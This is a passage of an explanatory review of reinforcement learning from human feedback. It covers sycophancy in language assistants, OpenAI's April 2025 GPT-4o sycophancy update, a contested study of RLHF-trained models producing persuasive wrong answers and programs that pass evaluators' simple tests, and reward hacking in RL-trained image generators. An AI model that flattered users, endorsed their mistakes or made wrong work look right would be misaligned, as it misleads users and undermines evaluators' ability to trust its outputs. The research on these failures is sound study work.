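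Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in ways that make the response worse, such as agreeing with a false claim. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

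To see whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, the team analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression predicted people's choices from those differences. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. The human labels therefore slightly favor agreement, along with many other features.

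In a second test, the team wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive responses that agreed with the user, each selected from 4,096 drafts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison isn't quite fair, because people may have good reason to want an explanation, which a bare correction lacks. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

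Crowdworkers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, so they presumably made many of these errors because they did not know the truth.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the outputs less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. Placing a request for truthful answers before the conversation made the same reward model select less sycophantic responses. The model could therefore distinguish truthful responses better than its ordinary scores suggested, and at least part of the problem was what the labels had trained it to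 reward.

### When training increases agreement

Results on whether optimization makes sycophancy worse are mixed. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective to derive a condition under which it does. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Suppose a prompt contains a false claim, and the reference model agrees with the claim with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the corrections.

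The optimum multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. The probability of agreement therefore becomes $p\,m_1/Z$, and the change is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{Z} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. If every agreeing response scores 1 point more than every correction and the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the optimal model agrees 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 0.5$.

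When the reference model almost always corrects the claim, the factor $p(1-p)$ is small, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that this effectively eliminates the increase in agreement. This conclusion holds only for moderate optimization. If the reference model agrees 1% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$ but 99.6% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the condition is approximately that agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that labelers prefer the first. Averaging these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing response and one correction gives the gap in average reward. If the average is in favor of agreement, a reward model that fits the labelers' preferences perfectly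 will give agreeing responses the higher average reward. When Bradley-Terry does not fit the labels exactly, this still holds if the labelers' bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

The average log-odds of a set of preferences can differ in sign from a simple count of them. Suppose a prompt has one possible correction and ten equally likely agreeing responses. Labelers prefer each of nine agreeing responses to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is awful, only 1% of the time. Overall they choose agreement 54% of the time, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so very weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. At $\beta = 1$, optimization nearly eliminates the awful response and makes the other nine more likely, and agreement rises from 20% to 25%. A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can therefore increase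 sycophancy under stronger optimization.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests and added a user's false belief or an unfounded objection. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

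They then applied best-of-n sampling to these prompts. As $n$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. The definition of best-of-n nearly guarantees this result, but the test isn't circular, because the team had measured the reward gap on responses from a different model. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised counterpart. These experiments start from finished reward models, so they are better evidence that a reward favoring agreement leads to sycophancy than that the labels lead to such a reward.

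The proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first example, with $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 point, which returns the rate of agreement to 20%. Of all output distributions that agree no more often than the reference model, the penalty produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum, so by that measure it changes the rest of the training as little as possible.

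Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. They cite earlier work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Detection is the harder problem, because the penalty can only be applied after identifying which claims are false and which responses agree with them, and a generator can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's. Even a perfect detector would only prevent sycophancy from increasing and would not remove what the reference model already had.

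That starting level may be considerable. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models with only pretraining to finished assistants. They used multiple-choice questions and measured how far suggesting a wrong answer reduced the model's lead for the correct one, in log-odds. This measure is useful because two models can be swayed equally but change their answers at different rates. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 2 will not.

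Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Base models largely kept their stated answers when the user merely objected, but every version with further training gave them up more often. Some of those versions had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, so preference data cannot be the sole cause. The finding fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which the reward can only amplify agreement the reference model already produces.

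### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT users judge responses to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on those clicks to the training of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT.

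The resulting update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

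Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that three changes each shift the difference by 0.4 points in favor of the flattering one. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Testing each change by itself would not reveal the problem.

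OpenAI's tests of the combined model missed the sycophancy too. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured it. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. This test relied on much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged, so it was poorly suited to finding cases where that approval was mistaken. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

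OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over behavioral problems even when user data looked good. Its explanation of the cause is plausible but unproven. The company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

### Answers that mislead evaluators

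People can notice flattery when they look for it, but training might also teach a generator to make wrong answers look right, which would be worse. Wen and colleagues studied this by comparing each of two 7-billion-parameter models before and after PPO. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve hard coding problems.

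For the questions, the team tried two learned reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of different models. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing two or three simple tests on average.

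The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They approved more of the models' outputs after reinforcement learning, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
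|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the original model's failed them, even though the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's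 passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

The reading task was close to impossible in the time allowed, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. Even before training, the evaluators' error rate was above 40%, and guessing would give 50%. The results therefore apply best to hurried judges who have to rely on the argument they are given, although many of the people who supply preference data may work in similar conditions. The programming result is also weaker evidence about reward models than it looks, because the training reward was a poor automatic test. The generator learned to pass that test without solving the problem, and it fooled people because they relied on similar tests.

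Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. As a check on their implementation, Wen and colleagues had trained on the true reward and found that correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people much less. But that check does not use the learned reward models, so it could not have revealed a fault in them.

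The evaluators in the original study accepted more wrong answers, so the outputs were misleading regardless of what produced them. But the bugs cast doubt on whether a normal training run would produce such outputs, and the percentages in the table do not reliably estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

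## The recipe for image generators, 2023 to 2026

Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, do not provide a probability for a finished picture as language models do for a response. In 2023 researchers found two ways to train them without one. The first uses the probability of each small step in making the picture, and the second passes the reward model's gradient back into the generator.

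### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Developers add known amounts of noise to real pictures and train a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the software starts with an array of pure noise, $x_T$, uses the network's prediction to compute a slightly cleaner array, $x_{T-1}$, and repeats this until it reaches the finished picture, $x_0$, typically after 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of the experiments below, removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

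Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, which makes the step a random draw from a normal distribution:

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_t, t, c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, the network determines the mean $\mu$, and the developers fix $\sigma_t$ in advance. The probability density of a single step is easy to calculate, but the density of the finished picture is hard to calculate because it requires summing over the countless paths through the noise that lead to that picture.

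### Reward models for pictures

The most direct equivalent of a language reward model predicts which of two pictures a person would prefer. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts from real users. The annotators first rated each picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. The team turned the rankings into 136,892 pairs and used them to train a reward model, also called ImageReward, with the same loss that developers use for text. The model builds on BLIP, which processes images and text together. ImageReward overfitted quickly, and freezing some of its layers helped.

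On new prompts, ImageReward predicted 65.1% of people's choices, compared with 54.8% for CLIP, a general model that measures how well an image matches a caption. The annotators agreed with one another only 65.3% of the time, but by the calculation given earlier for InstructGPT's labelers, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 78% of the time. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised ImageReward's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

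A scorer this unreliable on single pairs can still rank whole generators well, because many of its errors average out. Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by hand, and ImageReward's average scores gave the same order. Accurate averages matter less for reinforcement learning, which acts on the scores of individual pictures.

Two other preference scorers, PickScore and HPSv2, start from CLIP, which converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. Fine-tuning shifts these embeddings so that the picture people prefer is more similar to the caption. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the web app that supplied PickScore's training data. A user writes a prompt, sees two pictures and chooses one, and a new picture replaces the one rejected. Users judged pictures for their own prompts, so they knew what they had wanted, while ImageReward's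 annotators had to guess. HPSv2 learned from 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images, and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that its developers selected prompts and images to avoid the biases of earlier datasets.

All three give an image the same score for everyone, although people's tastes differ. The Pick-a-Pic data include user identifiers, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons.

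Aesthetic scorers rate a picture without using the prompt, so an attractive painting of the wrong animal could get a high score. The LAION aesthetic predictor applies a linear formula to CLIP's embedding of the picture, and its developers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the highest-rated pictures were mostly artwork.

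Object detectors, which learn to draw boxes around the objects named in a query, can check composition, such as whether a picture contains four wolves. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a detector to train Stable Diffusion to leave people out of its pictures of a farmers' market. The reward depended only on the detector's confidence and the size of its boxes, so it did not measure anything outside the query, such as how the vegetables looked.

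Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can check almost any property that a question can express. Black and colleagues had one such model, LLaVA, describe each picture, and rewarded pictures whose descriptions were close in meaning to the prompt. Other developers fine-tune a multimodal model to score pictures, or use the probability that it gives a particular answer to a question about the picture as the reward. All these rewards are limited by what the model can recognize, so a model that can't reliably count eight turtles can't be used to teach a generator to draw that many.

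*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models from all these families detect visible defects, such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. Its test set has 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound and one defective picture for the same prompt. The table shows in how many pairs each reward model scored the sound picture higher, scored both equally or scored the defective one higher. Grounding DINO is an object detector. ORM and UnifiedReward are fine-tuned multimodal models, and ORM evaluates only whether a picture matches its prompt.

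| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Equal | Defective picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

HPSv2 did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor usually scored the defective picture higher. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both pictures the same score, as expected, since an extra arm doesn't change whether a picture shows a tennis player. A generator trained on either one would seldom be penalized for the extra arm. The test set is small, and Hong and colleagues built it while developing their own reward for detecting defects, so the exact rates may not hold for other pictures.

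### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black and colleagues' algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision. The generator receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished picture. A language model similarly writes a response token by token and gets one score at the end, so an update like PPO's can work here too. One round of the better of DDPO's two versions goes as follows.

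1. The generator makes 256 pictures in 50 steps each. The software stores every intermediate picture and the probability density of every step.
2. The reward model scores the finished pictures.
3. The software keeps a running average and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. It subtracts the average from each new score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage, which applies equally to all 50 steps of the picture.
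4. The optimizer makes the steps of pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the steps of the others less likely. It makes four updates per round, each using 64 pictures.
5. Clipping limits each update, as in PPO. The team found that they needed a clip range of 0.0001, whereas 0.2 is common for language models.

The third step serves the same purpose as PPO's value model. It resembles GRPO's comparison within a group, except that its average accumulates over many rounds.

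To see what the fourth step does to the network, take the logarithm of the normal density:

$$\log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

To make a step more likely, the update moves the predicted mean towards the value the sampler drew. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the array, $\sigma_t$ is 0.10, and the random draw gives 0.62. The slope of the log density with respect to the mean is $(0.62 - 0.50)/0.10^2 = 12$. If the finished picture has an advantage of 1.5, the update pushes the mean up with a strength of 18. If the advantage is −1.5, it pushes the mean down equally hard. Most of the noise in any one picture had nothing to do with its score, so the useful part of this push appears only when averaged over many pictures.

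The simpler alternative at the time was to generate pictures, give more weight to those with high scores, and continue ordinary diffusion training on them. In the DDPO paper's comparison, DDPO achieved higher rewards than this method on all three tasks, which rewarded small image files, large image files and high aesthetic scores. The weighted method relies on a loss that only approximates the probability of the finished picture, while DDPO uses the exact probability density of each denoising step.

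With LLaVA's descriptions as the reward, the team trained one model on prompts for 45 animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model had always failed on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, since every picture would have failed. The model improved on it by also learning from prompts that sometimes succeeded. It also improved on animals outside the training list and on new activities, such as taking an exam.

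DDPO had no KL penalty. Black and colleagues looked through each model's checkpoints and showed results from the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

### A KL penalty for pictures

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar algorithm at the same time and included a KL penalty. They wanted to penalize the divergence between the finished pictures of the trained model and those of the original one, but nobody can calculate this directly. They therefore penalized an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each step. For normal distributions with the same variance, this is

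$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu(x_t, t, c) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

where the average is over noisy pictures from the trained model. The sum on the right is the divergence between entire denoising paths. Someone who sees only the finished pictures has less information for telling the two models apart than someone who sees the whole path, so the divergence between finished pictures cannot be larger.

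The bound can be very loose, and its values are not comparable with those for text. While denoising, Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel picture with 16,384 numbers. If the two models' means differ by a tenth of $\sigma_t$ in each number, each step contributes $16{,}384 \times 0.01/2$, or about 82 nats. Fifty steps add up to about 4,100 nats, while Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers had diverged from their starting model by less than 20 nats.

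To save computation, DPOK's update does not account for how changing the network also changes which noisy pictures it will produce. Shah and colleagues studied a similar omission in language models.

With ImageReward as the reward, DPOK corrected some of Stable Diffusion's mistakes. The original model drew whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand. After training, it drew flowers, and the average reward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. On a set of 183 varied prompts, the average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while the LAION aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, barely changed (5.31 to 5.35).

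How much the penalty contributed is less clear. Fan and colleagues trained with and without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, some pictures had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. But Black and colleagues trained DDPO on DPOK's four main prompts without any penalty and got higher scores than DPOK on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. They used DPOK's published scores and different training settings, so this comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect either. On one prompt, "four wolves in the park", DDPO's aesthetic score began to fall before the model had generated 25,000 pictures.

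### Passing the reward model's gradient back

DDPO and DPOK use only the reward model's score, which is one number per picture. Most image reward models are neural networks, so software can also calculate the gradient, which describes how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. For a color picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers, each giving the direction in which to change one color value to raise the score. Training with the gradient removes the need to find out by trial and error which parts of the generator's random noise helped.

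Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), by Xu and colleagues, was an early example. They noticed that ImageReward's scores usually distinguished good pictures from bad ones before denoising had finished. At any step, the network can predict the finished picture directly. In a 40-step run, these predictions all scored badly up to step 15, and their quality was generally recognizable from step 30. ReFL therefore denoises normally until a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that last prediction into the network. It alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned pictures to prevent rapid overfitting.

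Clark and colleagues instead passed the gradient back through the entire sampling process, in a method called DRaFT. To save memory, they trained only small matrices added to the network (a method called LoRA) and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them all. The full gradient worked poorly because it tends to explode as it passes back through the steps. If each of 50 steps multiplied the gradient by 1.2, it would grow about 9,000-fold. Passing it back through only the last few steps worked better, and using only the last step gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. Because every step uses the same network weights, training through the last step alone still changed the whole sampling process.

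Xu and colleagues reported that training through only the last step was very unstable and gave bad pictures, but Clark and colleagues found that it did slightly better than ReFL. It isn't clear why their results differ.

Clark and colleagues report that their methods learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO when trained on the LAION aesthetic score. They compared against a new run by Black's team because the results in the original DDPO paper came from faulty code. The task used only 45 animal prompts and a reward that is easy to differentiate, so the speedup could be quite different on other tasks. They also did a longer run on many prompts, with a reward that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The resulting model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time.

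The faster method works with fewer kinds of reward, because every operation between the network and the score must have a usable gradient. This rules out a person's click, or a reward like Black and colleagues' that has LLaVA write a description. Developers can sometimes build a differentiable substitute, as Clark and colleagues did for JPEG compression. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes work on learned substitutes for other rewards.

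Some researchers also expect these methods to exploit a reward model's errors sooner. Hong and colleagues attribute this hypothesis to an earlier paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion models, where the reasoning was that the gradient gives direct access to the reward model's weaknesses. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare the problem to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier confident in a wrong answer. Following the gradient is the standard way to find such changes. A policy gradient method can find them only through random noise, which is unlikely to produce a change that requires thousands of pixels to shift in a coordinated way.

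Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion with DRaFT to raise its HPSv2 score. They measured how far that score would drop if each picture were changed slightly in the worst direction, and called this sharpness. As sharpness rose, the pictures' scores on two reward models not used in training fell, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the comparison with adversarial attacks, but sharpness and the outside scores may both simply have changed as training went on. The experiment also had no policy gradient run. Showing that gradient methods are hacked sooner in a sense that matters would require comparing them with policy gradient methods at the same proxy reward, because a method that learns 200 times faster will reach every stage of training sooner, including reward hacking.

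### Flow models and GRPO

Many newer image generators are flow models. Their network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a partly formed picture should change, and the sampler follows it from noise to a finished picture. The usual sampler adds no further noise, so the starting noise determines the result.

DRaFT works with any differentiable sampler and used a deterministic one in its main experiments. GRPO, however, needs the ratio between a step's probability under the updated generator and its probability under the old one. A deterministic generator can take only one step from a given point, and even a slight update changes that step. The recorded step then has probability zero under the updated generator, and there is no gradient to make it more likely. Different starting noise would still give a group of different pictures to compare, but GRPO could not use their scores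 to update the generator.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, solve this by using a random sampler during training. Simply adding noise would spoil the pictures, so the sampler also has to correct for it. If $v$ is the velocity and $p_s$ is the distribution of partly formed pictures at time $s$, the change is

$$dx = v\,ds \quad\longrightarrow\quad dx = \Big(v + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla \log p_s(x)\Big)ds + \sigma\,dW$$

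where $dW$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The noise spreads the pictures out, and the added term pulls them back towards more probable ones at exactly the rate needed to cancel the spread.

For example, if a single number follows a standard normal distribution and $v = 0$, its distribution should stay the same, but noise alone would make its variance grow by $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. Here $\nabla \log p_s(x) = -x$, so the correction is $-\sigma^2 x/2$, which reduces a variance of 1 at the same rate. In a flow model that starts from Gaussian noise, the correction can be calculated from the velocity, without a second network. Each short step is now a draw from a normal distribution, as in DDPO, so GRPO's ratios are well defined. In principle, developers can return to the deterministic sampler after training, because both samplers produce the same distribution of pictures.

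He, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *GARDO* that GRPO has been more successful on image generators than earlier methods based on PPO or simpler policy gradients. They credit Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO with strong performance on leading flow models. GRPO also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as whether software can read the words on a pictured shop sign. But each such check measures only one property, and in an example from *GARDO*, Flow-GRPO raised the score for legible text while the rest of the picture became noisy and blurred.

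### Generators that write pictures as tokens

Some image generators work like language models. Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, represents a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, predicts them one at a time, and uses a decoder to turn them into pixels. Every token has an explicit probability, so GRPO works just as it does for text. The main change is that the software must decode the picture before the reward model can score it. Unlike a language model, the generator cannot raise its score by producing more tokens, because every picture of a given size has the same number of them.

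By 2025 developers commonly combined several rewards, as Hong and colleagues' summary of four methods shows. T2I-R1 and AR-GRPO both train generators that produce tokens.

| Method | Type of generator | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Flow | PickScore, and a check of composition |
| DanceGRPO | Diffusion and flow | HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
| T2I-R1 | Tokens | HPS, Grounding DINO, a model that answers questions about pictures, and ORM |
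| AR-GRPO | Tokens | HPSv2.1, CLIP, an image quality scorer, and a multimodal model that judges realism |

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro with different rewards and tested it on WISE, a benchmark that combines consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality in one score. The original model scored 0.278. Training raised this to 0.329 with Grounding DINO alone, 0.359 with HPS alone, 0.370 with ORM alone, 0.379 with HPS and Grounding DINO together, and 0.392 with T2I-R1's four rewards. Consistency carries 70% of the weight, which may favor rewards that check whether the image matches the prompt. Training with a single reward also lowered the model's scores on some of the other automatic measures tracked during training.

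## What image generators learn to exploit, 2023 to 2026

In some of the earliest examples, the reward was an exact measurement, with no errors to exploit. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion to make pictures of animals that compress to small JPEG files, and the trained model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When they rewarded large files instead, the model filled the pictures with fine noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly. In both cases, training degraded qualities of the pictures that file size does not measure.

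Failures are harder to diagnose when the reward is learned. Training on the LAION aesthetic score turned realistic pictures into drawings. The score may have accurately reflected its raters' preference for artwork, but a user who wants a photograph would still be disappointed. When the reward came from LLaVA's descriptions, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for cartoons. Black and colleagues suggested that most pictures of chess-playing animals in Stable Diffusion's original training data may be cartoons, which would make the style a by-product of following the prompt. They also suggested that LLaVA may recognize cartoons more easily, which would mean the generator was exploiting the reward. Scoring cartoons and photographs of the same scene would help distinguish these explanations.

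DRaFT, which trains the generator using the reward model's gradient, had similar problems. According to Hong and colleagues, its developers reported that trained models sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. He and colleagues cite the same work and a later paper on video for outputs with extreme saturation or noise.

### Training one generator on four rewards

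In January 2026, Hong and colleagues compared rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, which generates images as tokens, separately on four rewards for about 3,000 steps each: the preference score HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, HPS and the detector together, and ORM, which scores only whether an image matches its prompt. They also tracked several scores that were not part of the reward.

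Each run mostly improved the kind of score it trained on. With HPS as the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while scores for composition and for matching the prompt fell. The HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, the reward rose, while HPS, the aesthetic score and a separate measure of image quality fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run.

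Training on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, and adding the detector did not fix this. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes centered on the requested object, presumably because such objects are easy to recognize. All four settings produced malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

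It isn't clear that training caused the malformed structure, which Hong and colleagues treat as a universal form of reward hacking. Their defect-detection score did not rise meaningfully in any run, so the rewards failed to remove the defects. But Janus-Pro-1B may have drawn just as many before training. The falls in other automatic scores are also hard to interpret, because those scores contain errors.

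On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges the pictures, all four rewards improved the 1-billion-parameter generator's consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Hacking was clearer in the 7-billion-parameter version. Training it on HPS raised its aesthetic score but lowered its consistency and realism scores, and its overall score fell below the original model's. The smaller generator started from a much lower level, so it may have had more to gain from almost any reward.

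### A reward for visible defects

Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs each contain one picture with defects and one without. ImageReward scored the picture without defects higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53% and the aesthetic predictor in 42%, counting each tie as half a correct choice. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the defective picture higher, at 0.290 against 0.227.

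The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an open multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the share of probability that the model gives to "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues improved the question put to the model without changing the model's weights. They started from a single sentence and about 200 labeled pictures. In each round, the software finds pictures that the model misjudges with the current wording, analyzes the errors, rewrites the question accordingly, and keeps the wordings that best predict the labels. One resulting version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward ranked the picture without defects higher in 80% of the test pairs.

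The table shows what happened on WISE when the team added ArtifactReward to HPS during training.

| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
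| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

For the smaller generator, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and aesthetics fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues expected some drop in aesthetics because ArtifactReward discourages the exaggerated colors that HPS rewards.

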